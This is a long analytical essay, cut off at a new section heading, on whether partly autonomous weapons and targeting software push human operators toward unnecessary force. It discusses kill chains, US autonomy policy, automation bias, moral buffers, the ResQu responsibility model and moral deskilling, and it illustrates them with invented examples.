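# Do partly autonomous weapons make human operators use force unnecessarily?

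## What the claim says and which weapons it concerns

In a partly autonomous weapon system, machines perform some steps of an attack and people perform others. The term covers the weapon and its sensors, software and crew. Examples include most modern air defences, many attack drones, and the software military staffs now use to choose targets. Armed forces buy these systems because machines can sort radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted calls far faster than people can, and because an incoming missile may leave a crew only seconds to respond.

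Critics of partly autonomous weapons argue that even when a human operator takes the final step, the automated steps before it hide facts and doubts that should weigh on a decision to kill. They argue that these steps also weaken social pressures, such as having to justify oneself to a colleague, that might make someone hesitate. As a result, they say, the operator uses force that a fully informed person would have withheld. This differs from the familiar objection to "killer robots", which concerns weapons that attack with no human decision at all. If the critics are right, the problem would remain even in weapons that never fire without a person's approval.

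Killing may increase for several reasons after a military adopts automation, and public debate tends to conflate them. People may defer to a machine, machines may propose more targets than a human staff could find, and commanders may loosen the thresholds for attack. The critics' claim is mainly about deference, though a large number of proposed targets can make deference worse by leaving less time to review each one.

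### One attack, step by step

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from detecting a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Armed forces divide it up in various ways, but six steps are enough to follow an attack: detect, identify, select, approve, strike and assess. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, traces a fictional attack. Its techniques are ones that Airwars says advanced militaries already use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. The story is a good guide to how such a chain could run, but Airwars wrote it to show how things go wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often a chain fails.

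In one example of detection, an army is watching an enemy town. Over a month, its algorithms scan satellite images for changes and flag twelve sites. At one of them, unmarked trucks come and go from a disused community centre. The army draws an electronic boundary around the building so that software logs every phone that enters. Someone sends a text from a phone inside the boundary, and software intercepts and translates it. The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The translation contains the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency protocol.

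A decision-support system (software that analyses data and offers assessments a person may accept or reject) identifies the phone's owner as Christo, a 30-year-old man. A scoring program has already used residents' call records, social media links and camera footage to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely each person is to belong to the opposing army. Christo scores seven, the cut-off for membership. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and confirm or reject the rating, because the threat is considered imminent. Some of that evidence is thin. About 30% of Christo's Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, he called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras recorded him near a major base three times. The analyst confirms the rating without reading the rest of the file.

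In quick succession, the system writes an intelligence report, command signs off, and a surveillance drone goes up. The drone's software classifies four people loading trucks as military-aged males, based on their size and gait, and classifies the objects they are loading as boxes or crates. The analyst urgently recommends a strike before the convoy leaves. The military term for this recommendation is a target nomination, which is a proposal to attack someone or something, and most of its content comes from machines.

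If the commander agrees, a munition may steer itself onto the trucks, and staff will then compare images of the site from before and after the strike. The images show whether the trucks burned but not whether Christo was a fighter, so staff can miss a mistaken identification and record the strike as a success.

### What machines do in three kinds of system

The division of labour between operator and machine differs a good deal among air-defence batteries, loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target) and targeting software. The table shows a typical arrangement for each.

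| Step | Air defence in automatic mode | Loitering munition | Targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar finds and tracks objects | Onboard sensors search an area | Algorithms scan images, calls and phone locations |
| Identify | Software classifies each track | Computer vision recognises objects | Software labels sites and scores people |
| Select | Software ranks the threats | The operator picks, often from the machine's proposals | Software nominates and staff choose |
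| Approve | The crew can veto | The operator, in most models | A commander |
| Strike | The interceptor guides itself | The drone guides itself, at least in the final dive | A separate weapon |
| Assess | Radar shows whether the object is still flying | The operator, if the video link survives | Staff, with software to compare images |

Loitering munitions vary most in how much they do without an operator. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Israel's Harpy could detect and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, whereas human operators largely piloted early versions of the American Switchblade 600 and gave up control only for the final dive. Sources disagree about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone. Just Security writes that Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, can reportedly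 find, choose and attack targets with no operator involved. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says in one passage that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone, though Russia is closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. This disagreement matters little to the critics' claim, because a drone that chooses its own targets has no operator to mislead at the moment of attack. By contrast, CSIS counts three to six people behind a single first-person-view drone in an ordinary Ukrainian or Russian strike, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack.

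Targeting software has spread furthest through American forces. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command already uses Palantir's Maven Smart System. Targeting work also uses large language models, which in Airwars' story translate messages and sort social media posts. However, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model within an autonomous weapon system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

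### The categories in US policy

The most widely quoted scheme for classifying these weapons comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.) The 2023 text replaced a 2012 version but kept its definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word (Human Rights Watch, 2023). In June 2026 the White House ordered a further update within 90 days, but *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) still quoted the 2023 wording that November.

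Under the directive, an *autonomous* weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised* system is an autonomous one whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A *semi-autonomous* system is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. In everyday debate, people say that supervised weapons have a human "on the loop" and semi-autonomous ones have a human "in the loop". The department's policy requires a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not require a human in the loop or use that phrase, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 reissue.

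Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target, and the department defines selection narrowly, as identifying a target "for engagement". Software in a semi-autonomous system may acquire, track and identify *potential* targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise selected targets, time the shot and guide the munition to the target, provided that the operator keeps control over which targets to select. The human contribution can therefore shrink to deciding which potential targets become targets. If a weapon system had found Christo's building, named and scored its visitor and classed the people at the trucks, it would still count as semi-autonomous because a person approved the target.

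The human decision covers even more when a person selects a specific target group rather than a single target. The department's examples of such a group are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels; a model of tank is too general. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the officer who approved the attack on the group really chose the tank that the swarm hits.

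None of these categories depends on how intelligent a machine is. Lundgren and Wood call the American definition, which many states, scholars and campaigners share, the "standard view". They note that it covers decades-old missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles and even landmines (the directive itself excludes mines). A UN expert group agreed on a similar definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons in 2026, adding only that the engagement results in loss of life.

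The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from approval by the senior review panel. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage objects rather than people. These exemptions cover most of the weapons that are supposed to rely on a crew's judgement. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, so the status of targeting software is unclear. CSIS wants software that selects targets and directs force to be treated as a weapon system. Whether or not that is good regulation, the claim about unnecessary force has to include such software, because it may shape a decision long before anyone arms a weapon.

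### Authority on paper and authority in practice

Decision authority is the power to settle a step of an attack. Orders and job descriptions assign it formally, and in Airwars' story the analyst holds it over identification and the commander over the strike. Who holds it in practice depends on whose contribution could still have changed the outcome. The analyst has three minutes and an unverifiable translation. Somebody had earlier set the cut-off at seven rather than eight, and that choice probably did more to decide what happened to Christo than the analyst's confirmation did.

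A high approval rate does not prove that the analyst has lost authority over the decision. An analyst who confirms 98 of 100 nominations may be approving them without scrutiny, or may be working with an unusually accurate machine. The difference shows in how many wrong nominations the analyst rejects. Suppose ten of the hundred are wrong. If the analyst stops only one of them, the power to reject is mostly nominal, but if the analyst stops nine, it is real, even though the overall approval rate is still above 90%.

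Practice can also be stricter than the technology. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage. Sometimes the facts are in dispute. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, which led some analysts to call them fully autonomous. The manufacturer rejects that reading and says that a human operator performs the drone's precision strikes.

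*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, warns that when people and machines depend on each other but work at different speeds, technology may end up driving human decisions, whatever guardrails are in place. That risk would grow if people vetoed strikes instead of approving them, because a strike would then go ahead unless someone objected. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* relays a June 2026 Bloomberg report that revised US targeting doctrine makes this change, but it is a company blog's second-hand account of an unpublished text and deserves little weight.

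### What counts as unnecessary force

Unnecessary force is force that a person who knew the relevant facts and had time to weigh them would not have chosen. This definition rightly mentions neither machines nor law. Lundgren and Wood ask that definitions in this field be "non-prejudicial", meaning that their wording should not settle questions that need argument. A definition that tied unnecessary force to automation would make the critics right without any argument.

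In an invented case, a crew is guarding an ammunition depot with a short-range missile battery. The software marks a slow, low track as a hostile drone and the crew, with twenty seconds to act, fires. The track was a light aircraft taking a patient to hospital. Its flight plan had reached brigade headquarters that morning, but the crew's display does not show flight plans. The force was unnecessary, because anyone who had seen the plan would have held fire, but it may still have been lawful. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Whether they complied depends largely on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

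The same case shows a weakness in the definition. Suppose the pilot had filed no plan and had switched off the radio. A person who knew the facts would still have held fire, but nobody on the ground could have known them, and it would be odd to blame the way the crew and machine shared the work. The claim about automation must therefore cover only facts that the force could have learned.

Force can be unnecessary even when nothing malfunctions. Suppose targeting software correctly identifies a warehouse as an enemy arms store, a commander approves a lawful strike, and two guards die. A liaison officer had reported that the garrison meant to surrender the next morning, but the software builds its target files from imagery and phone data alone, and the commander hadn't read the report. A commander who had read it would have waited a day. The force was therefore unnecessary, although there was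 no technical error and, in particular, no false positive (a civilian, friendly unit or harmless object wrongly classified as a target). If the software then finds nine more arms stores and the commander bombs them all, as an informed commander would have, the number of strikes rises tenfold but the amount of unnecessary force doesn't change.

Strike counts are therefore weak evidence of unnecessary force. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, 1,000 of them within 24 hours. These figures show that the campaign was very fast, but not how many of the strikes a better-informed officer would have called off. A clean safety record can also mislead. The Department of Defense wants to minimise "unintended engagements", roughly force against people or objects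 that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The warehouse strike would not count as one, because the commander meant to hit the warehouse.

The imagined informed person must also work under the same rules of engagement, the orders on when and against whom a force's members may use force. If a commander raises the number of bystanders a strike may kill from five to fifteen, operators who know everything may fire where they would once have held back, and the extra deaths result from the order. The informed person is also not the same as a crew without machines, which may know less than a crew with them. Whether unaided people would show more restraint is a separate dispute.

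### The claim as a chain of premises

Spelled out, the critics' argument needs four premises:

1. Automation removes or reshapes information that bears on the decision to attack.
2. Operators do not restore what has gone missing.
3. The errors that result lean toward force.
4. An informed person would have held back.

Premise 1 is the easiest to check, because investigators can compare the data from a force's files and sensors with what appeared on the operator's screen. They have to count the information operators gained as well as the information that never reached them, because radar software shows a crew a great deal that it would not otherwise know.

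The test of premise 2 is how long operators spend on a case, whether they open the underlying material, and whether they reject wrong nominations more often than right ones. Experimenters can plant wrong outputs and observe how operators respond. Field records are weaker evidence because often nobody establishes which nominations were wrong.

Critics tend to give premise 3 little attention. Supporting it requires counting both the attacks that crews wrongly made and those they wrongly withheld, and a list of wrongful strikes leaves out the second kind. The same crews might be failing to stop real attackers just as often.

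Premise 4 is about what an informed operator would have done, which no log can record. The closest we can get is to give the complete file to independent officers who don't know how the strike turned out and ask what they would have ordered, or to run an experiment in which one group gets all the facts and ample time. Some of these people will still choose to fire. Suppose that in 100 strikes the display left out something important in 40, the crew failed to recover it in 30 of those, and an informed person would have held back in six of those 30. Then the missing information led to unnecessary force in 6% of strikes, even though the display left out something important in 40%.

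The usual explanation for premise 2 is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of resulting mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output despite available evidence against it, as when a crew fires at an airliner because the screen labels it hostile. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine gave no alert, as when an analyst does not check a building for children because the software gave no warning about civilians. Airwars uses the term more loosely, for deferring to AI outputs without questioning them. But deference can be reasonable when the machine is accurate. If a "hostile" label is right nine times in ten, an operator relies on it too much by treating it as nearly certain and too little by treating it as a coin toss.

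Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Whether trusting the machine makes operators more or less likely to fire depends on its output. For example, a crew that trusts a wrong "harmless" label lets a missile through, while a crew that disbelieves a correct "civilian aircraft" label may shoot the aircraft down.

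## Theory: how layers of automation could tilt a decision toward force

Theorists have described several ways in which automating the earlier steps of an attack could impair the human decision at the end. Most of these accounts explain why an operator would defer to a machine. That does not fully support the critics' claim that partly autonomous weapons lead to unnecessary force, because deferring to advice to hold fire reduces force. To support the claim fully, an account must also explain why the mistakes would tend toward striking.

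### A label in place of a scene

Cameras and radars often record ambiguous scenes. Software estimates how well a scene fits each category, and a cut-off turns the estimate into a label. Suppose a classifier puts the chance that a man on a roof is an enemy lookout at 62%, and the cut-off is 60%. The operator's screen shows the word "hostile", just as it would at 99%. It doesn't show the 38% chance that the man is only mending the roof, or the tool bag that suggested he was.

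In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey explains why an operator may not notice that information is missing. Sharkey, who chairs a committee of academics that campaigns for limits on robot weapons, borrows a distinction from psychology between fast, automatic reasoning and slow deliberation. Deliberation needs attention and memory, and stress easily disrupts it. When people reason automatically, they settle on one reading of a scene, invent a story to connect the fragments, believe what they are told and don't consider what evidence is missing. Someone who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles. A man firing a rifle may look like an attacker until the observer looks around and sees a wolf going after the man's goats.

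Some facts never reach the software. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, points out that AI works only on what somebody has turned into data, and that friendship, enmity and culture are much harder to label than chairs or cats. Operators also struggle to tell what the software based a label on. Schwarz cites a neural network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. A subordinate who receives a dubious order usually knows something of the commander's background and prejudices and can allow for them, but few operators know a classifier well enough to allow for its biases.

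The label therefore hides a psychological factor (doubt) and a situational one (the context that might have resolved it). Neither loss makes force in particular more likely. If the operator sees the label "harmless" instead of an equally doubtful scene, the same habits of mind lead them to hold fire. Sharkey's examples also count against the mechanism, because the person who mistakes muckrakes for rifles is looking at the scene itself, without a label. A label can prevent that mistake. In Airwars' story, the software classified the objects going onto the trucks as "boxes or crates", a more cautious description than a frightened analyst might have given.

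### A question about stopping

A soldier who notices something suspicious normally has to make the case for attacking it. A target nomination comes with that case already made, so the person who receives it has to find a reason to refuse. An analyst who approves a nomination may never have to explain the decision, whereas one who refuses may have to tell a superior why a possible enemy is still alive. Because a nomination, unlike a label, always favors force, deferring to nominations produces more strikes than careful review would. This is the clearest way that deference leads to unnecessary force.

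How strongly the nomination pushes depends on what happens when nobody acts. Sharkey ranks weapons on a five-step scale, which grew out of Sharkey's *Staying in the loop* (2016), a chapter that classifies weapons by how people supervise them:

1. A person deliberates before any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program picks the target and a person must approve it.
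4. A program picks the target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program picks the target and attacks without anyone's involvement.

Sharkey would let a system list targets for an operator to choose from, but only if the operator has time to deliberate. He would reject full autonomy, as well as systems that choose the target and leave the operator only to approve or veto the attack. He objects to approval because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, and to a veto because attacking by default undermines the presumptions in humanitarian law that protect civilians.

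Suppose an operator receives 100 target nominations and runs out of time to review ten. If strikes require the operator's approval, those ten do not happen, but if strikes go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, all ten happen, whatever their merits. The operator is equally attentive in both cases, so the ten extra strikes result from the rule alone.

The difference between requiring an operator's approval and allowing a veto may be smaller than it looks. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) models an operator who always reaches a decision. Approval and veto then lead to the same strikes, because the person decides in both cases. However, the model leaves out time, and the argument against a veto is about operators who run out of time to decide. The model does show that a veto is no worse than approval when operators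 have time to consider every case. For a crew under missile attack, requiring approval can be deadlier than allowing a veto, because the weapon doesn't fire if the operator hesitates.

### Ranked lists and short deadlines

Sharkey regards ranked lists of targets as particularly dangerous. Someone in a hurry will tend to accept the top item because the comparison appears to be finished, though Sharkey says only that automation bias *could* have this effect and offers no measurements of it. A list that ranks forty buildings by military value also leaves out the options of waiting a day, warning the residents or arresting the man inside. Their absence is a situational factor that more clearly favours force, because every item on the list is something to attack.

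Deadlines take away the time needed to deliberate, so the operator falls back on automatic reasoning and accepts whatever the machine suggests, including advice to hold fire. Schwarz goes further and expects the outcome to be "more lethal, rather than less", because predictive systems create urgency and prompt people to act before they think. In support, Schwarz notes that the US Department of Defense openly wants AI to increase lethality. This is weak evidence that operators will use force unnecessarily, because an army also becomes more lethal when it gets better at hitting the right people.

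Automation also doesn't cause every deadline. A crew with a missile coming toward it has seconds to act with or without software, and software that sorts the radar picture in one second leaves the crew more of those seconds to think. The criticism is fairer when automation creates the time pressure, as in Airwars' story, where a machine translation triggered the emergency protocol that gave the analyst three minutes.

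### An invented town

An example with invented figures helps to separate deference from the other reasons why killing might increase. A town contains 50 fighters and 1,000 civilians. A classifier flags 45 of the fighters and 50 of the civilians, so it finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags only 5% of the civilians. More than half of the 95 people it flags are still civilians, because civilians outnumber fighters in the town by twenty to one.

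A human reviewer checks each nomination. For simplicity, this example assumes that reviewers never reject a real fighter and that each approval leads to a strike on one person. A careful reviewer who rejects 80% of the 50 false nominations approves strikes on 10 civilians, while a deferential reviewer who rejects only 20% approves strikes on 40. If the careful reviewer has to cover four such towns, there are 200 false nominations, and the same 80% rejection rate also leads to strikes on 40 civilians.

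| Case | Civilians flagged | False nominations rejected | Civilians struck | Fighters struck | Civilian share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 50 | 80% | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| Deferential reviewer | 50 | 20% | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| Careful reviewer, four towns | 200 | 80% | 40 | 180 | 18% |
| Careful reviewer, looser cut-off | 150 | 80% | 30 | 48 | 38% |

Unlike the number of civilians killed, the civilian share of strikes distinguishes the deferential reviewer from the careful one with four towns. But it can also rise when the reviewer has not changed. In the last row, a commander has lowered the classifier's cut-off, so that it flags 48 fighters and 150 civilians in a single town. The civilian share of strikes doubles, although the reviewer is just as careful as before. Only the rejection rate for false nominations shows whether the reviewer has become more deferential.

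In practice, reviewers also defer more when they have more nominations to check. A reviewer with 32 hours can give each of 95 nominations about 20 minutes, but each of 380 only about five. If the shorter review cuts the share of nominated civilians who are rejected from 80% to 50%, 100 civilians are approved as targets instead of 10. Of the extra 90, 30 would be approved even at the 80% rejection rate because there are more nominations, and the other 60 are approved because the review is hastier.

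The classifier also leaves 950 civilians and five fighters unflagged, which amounts to advice not to strike them. A reviewer who defers to that advice strikes none of them. Suppose the careful reviewer distrusts it and looks for missed fighters, finding three but also wrongly suspecting 4% of the unflagged civilians, or 38 people. Deferring to the classifier would have prevented all 41 of these strikes. With the 10 civilians from the flagged group, the careful reviewer strikes 48 civilians, compared with 40 for the deferential reviewer. If the careful reviewer wrongly suspected only 2%, the total would be 29. Judging independently of the classifier therefore spares civilians overall only if the reviewer's own suspicions are accurate enough.

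### Moral buffers

Operators may also check less because they feel less responsible for the result. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) argued that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves morally from what they do. The buffer lies in the tool or procedure, and it makes it easier for people to engage in what the psychologist Albert Bandura calls moral disengagement, in which they suspend their self-criticism so that they can behave badly.

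Cummings, an engineer, thought that a buffer could form in several ways, one of which is distance from the victim. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, participants believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. Cummings reports that 70% refused when they could see the victim, against 35% when the victim was out of sight and out of contact. A buffer could also form when people share a task, because they feel less responsible for it, and Cummings suggests that the computer becomes another member of the group. In a targeting chain, the designer who set the cut-off, the analyst who confirmed the score and the commander who signed can each regard the killing as mostly someone else's decision.

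People may also come to treat the machine as an authority. Cummings describes APACHE, a hospital scoring system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but overworked staff who have seen it make accurate recommendations may start to defer to it. They can then tell themselves that the computer turned off the life support. Small design choices may matter too. One military tool for planning missile strikes had a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, which Cummings thought could make planning people's deaths feel less serious.

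These mechanisms should affect the use of force differently. Distance keeps the operator from seeing the victim, and if that makes killing feel less grave, it should increase force whatever the machine advises. Shared responsibility and machine authority obscure the operator's own part in the decision, which makes it comfortable to follow the machine's advice, whether that is to use force or to hold back. Similarly, a doctor who uses an APACHE intensive-care score to avoid responsibility for a decision can as easily prolong treatment as end it.

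The evidence for the buffer is indirect. Milgram's experiments varied distance but involved no automation, and many air-defence crews are not far from the fighting. Cummings cites a flight-simulator experiment in which people who had to justify their decisions checked the automation better. But they made fewer errors of both omission and commission, so accountability seems to improve checking in general rather than restrain force in particular. As a remedy, Cummings proposes involving as few people as possible in each decision. This leaves fewer people to share the blame, but it may also remove the colleague to whom an operator would have had to explain a strike.

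### Operators who feel too responsible

Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy officer, doubts in *Conscientious Centaurs* that machines distance operators from killing. He observes that supporters of autonomous weapons, like their critics, often assume this distance exists. Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar, for instance, ask in *A Taste of Armageddon* whether armed forces should replace soldiers with machines to spare them moral injury, the lasting damage people suffer after doing or witnessing something they believe is deeply wrong. Alexander thinks operators may instead become morally "enmeshed" with the machine and feel its killings as their own.

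Alexander takes part of the argument from the philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that a chimpanzee and the stick it uses to reach a banana act as a single unit. In the same way, Alexander says, a Marine takes responsibility for a bullet that nobody can control once fired, and a company commander feels the weight of what distant subordinates do. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, mourned them when they were destroyed and occasionally risked their own lives to protect them. Alexander also draws on the idea of moral luck, that we judge people for things beyond their control. A truck driver who blamelessly kills a child will still feel remorse, and we would think it strange if the driver felt none. Alexander also cites a study that found no significant difference in mental-health diagnoses between American drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft.

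If operators expect to feel guilty about a death, they have a reason to hesitate, and Cummings's mechanism is much weaker. But most of Alexander's evidence concerns how people feel afterwards. People can feel remorse after approving a strike too readily, and may even feel it for that reason. The bomb-disposal teams had grown fond of the robot, not of anyone it might harm, and that fondness could make people trust a machine more. Drone crews also guide the weapon themselves and often watch their targets for a long time, whereas an analyst with three minutes and a score of seven out of ten sees far less of the person who may die. Both accounts could therefore be right about different jobs, with enmeshment more likely where operators see a lot of their targets and buffering more likely where they see little. Alexander calls the article a theoretical exploration and does not test the idea.

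### How much the operator really decides

How responsible people feel can differ from how much they influenced the outcome. Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, measures the influence. For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the final choice to an operator, the formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome for each detected object, either strike or no strike. Y is the machine's classification of that object as "target" or "not a target", so it also covers objects the machine did not flag. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when both answers are equally likely. H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome with no information, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the machine's classification. The remaining uncertainty must come from the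 operator, so the ratio H(Z | Y) / H(Z) gives the operator's share in determining the outcome, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the machine classifies half of all objects as targets. An operator who always follows the classification leaves no uncertainty and scores 0%. An operator who ignores it, and for independent reasons strikes half of the objects classified as targets and half of the rest, scores 100%. If the operator departs from the classification in 10% of cases in each group, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 and the score is 47%. At 2%, the score falls to 14%.

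Douer and Meyer then calculated what an ideal operator would do. They assumed that the operator is rational and knows how accurate the machine is, and that conditions stay stable. They also assumed that operator and machine use different, uncorrelated features of each object and weigh mistakes in the same way. Under these assumptions, the operator's share depends mostly on sensitivity, which is how well each can tell targets from harmless objects. When the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, the operator's share drops below 20%, and when it is more than triple, the share is close to zero. This happens even without automation bias, because a rational operator follows a much more sensitive machine. The share rises again if operator and machine weigh mistakes very differently. An operator who dreads killing civilians much more than the designers did should override even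 a superior machine fairly often.

In the invented town, the careful reviewer scores about 30% and the deferential one about 11%. Someone who approves all 95 nominations scores zero, despite having formal authority over every strike. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human has a real effect, and they warn that such a person may serve as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for outcomes the machine determined.

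ResQu measures whether the operator changed the outcomes, not whether the changes were improvements. A low score, like a high approval rate, does not show that anything went wrong, because the machine may have been accurate. A high score does not require good judgement, since a reviewer who tossed a coin over each nomination would score about 34%, slightly more than the careful reviewer.

### People as data points

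The mechanisms so far concern how well operators check a machine's work. Neil Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, make a broader claim about restraint. They argue that systematic killing degrades both the people it targets and the people who carry it out, and that AI-driven weapons intensify this process. They write mainly about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, with at most a human supervisor, but much of their argument applies wherever a system represents a person as a score or category.

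They take their framework from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. Kelman described three processes:

- **Authorization:** A legitimate authority approves the violence, and those who carry it out stop treating it as their own moral choice. Renic and Schwarz think that a machine's apparent superiority can do the authorizing, because few operators understand it well enough to challenge it.
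- **Routinization:** The organisation breaks killing into procedural tasks, so that people concentrate on doing each task well and have fewer occasions to ask whether they should do it.
- **Dehumanization:** The victims lose their standing as people, and the usual inhibitions no longer protect them. An American intelligence source quoted in the article said that analysts tracking someone for a drone strike eventually stopped using the person's name and thought of the target as just a "selector".

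The social factor lost here is the recognition of the target as a particular person. Renic and Schwarz explicitly say that this loss weakens restraint, so they predict more force as well as more deference. Their other reason for expecting more force is that fixed categories hide individual differences, including those that would show that somebody is not a legitimate target. The same lack of detail protects a fighter whom the software has classed as a civilian, but reviewers spend their time on the people it has flagged. For flagged people, a missing fact is more likely to be one that would have saved them.

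The historical evidence is less convincing. One of the article's main examples is the Vietnam War, in which US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's faith in numbers made the "body count" a measure of success and gave troops an incentive to count any dead Vietnamese as an enemy. The count encouraged killing because commanders rewarded it, and no machine was proposing targets to a deferential operator. The drone campaigns raise a similar problem. Renic and Schwarz report that the US government first justified the strikes as attacks on confirmed, high-level terrorists, and that standards slipped as the killing became routine. Barack Obama later said the machinery had become "too easy". This looks at least as much like commanders lowering the threshold for strikes as like operators failing to exercise judgement. In a footnote, Renic and Schwarz say that dehumanization in the drone programme occurred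 mainly among policymakers, and that many accounts of drone crews describe intimacy with their targets and psychological strain.

Their mechanism may therefore work mainly through the people who write the rules. If easy, impersonal killing tempts governments to permit more of it, that would still be a serious charge against automation, but a different one from the claim that operators use force they would have withheld had they known more.

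### Skills that fade

These mechanisms could all affect an operator on the first day of the job, but the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, considers what happens to a whole profession over many years. Following Aristotle, Vallor argues that nobody can reliably act well without moral skill, and that people acquire it only by practising and learning from their mistakes. Soldiers get this practice by deciding for themselves when to fire. If they only approve or veto a machine's proposals, they exercise a much narrower skill, perhaps for a fraction of a second at a time and across dozens of drones. Eventually the armed forces may have no one left who is qualified to overrule the machine, because a good supervisor needs experience of making the same kind of decision. Vallor calls this "moral deskilling" and doubts that simulators could prevent it, because nothing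 morally important depends on what a trainee does in one.

Operators could also lose experience, both their own and that of older colleagues who might have set an example. This should make them defer more to the machine, because an unpractised reviewer can't tell a bad target nomination from a good one. It is less clear whether they would also use more force. Vallor says that military virtues such as honour and compassion restrain soldiers from harming civilians. But the article's central claim is that deskilling would be a loss even if civilians suffered no additional harm, and Vallor grants for the sake of argument that machines may come to make fewer errors than the best soldiers. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu (2026) predicts that autonomous weapons will make soldiers slack off and that military ethics will gradually disappear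 as a result.

One objection is that soldiers in combat already make snap decisions with little moral reflection. Vallor replies that an army needs a good deal of moral skill somewhere in the chain of command to keep an operation from descending into chaos, even if many individuals lack it. A harder objection, from Hovd (2023) in *Tools of war and virtue*, is that Vallor's argument works only if soldiers have to learn military virtue in war. In that case, Hovd says, civilian politicians would have no basis for judging an army's conduct, and most modern soldiers would see too little combat to learn it.

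Hovd challenges the theory with one of Vallor's own examples of military virtue. In 1968 Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between US troops and the Vietnamese villagers they were massacring at My Lai. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a disciplined family that opposed racism, in the Boy Scouts and in the Episcopal church, and asks why someone with that character could not supervise an autonomous weapon well. Hovd thinks that if technology does erode military ethics, it is more likely to do so by changing what military institutions can do than by stunting individual soldiers' character. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, another article in the same debate, questions whether deskilling is the right concept for the problem.

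Hovd is persuasive about character, since people do learn decency and courage outside war. The objection has less force against a more modest version of Vallor's argument, that deciding whether six phone calls and three camera sightings show that a man is a fighter takes practice with that kind of evidence, which a good upbringing doesn't supply. Automation doesn't have to take that practice away. Vallor suggests software that points out morally important features of a battlefield or gives soldiers feedback on their own habits of decision, and a later paper, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2014), treats improvement in moral skill as a real but neglected possibility. An army could test the modest version fairly easily by planting false nominations among real ones to see whether officers who once built target files by hand catch more of them than officers who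 have only ever reviewed a machine's files.

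## Whether unaided people would show more restraint

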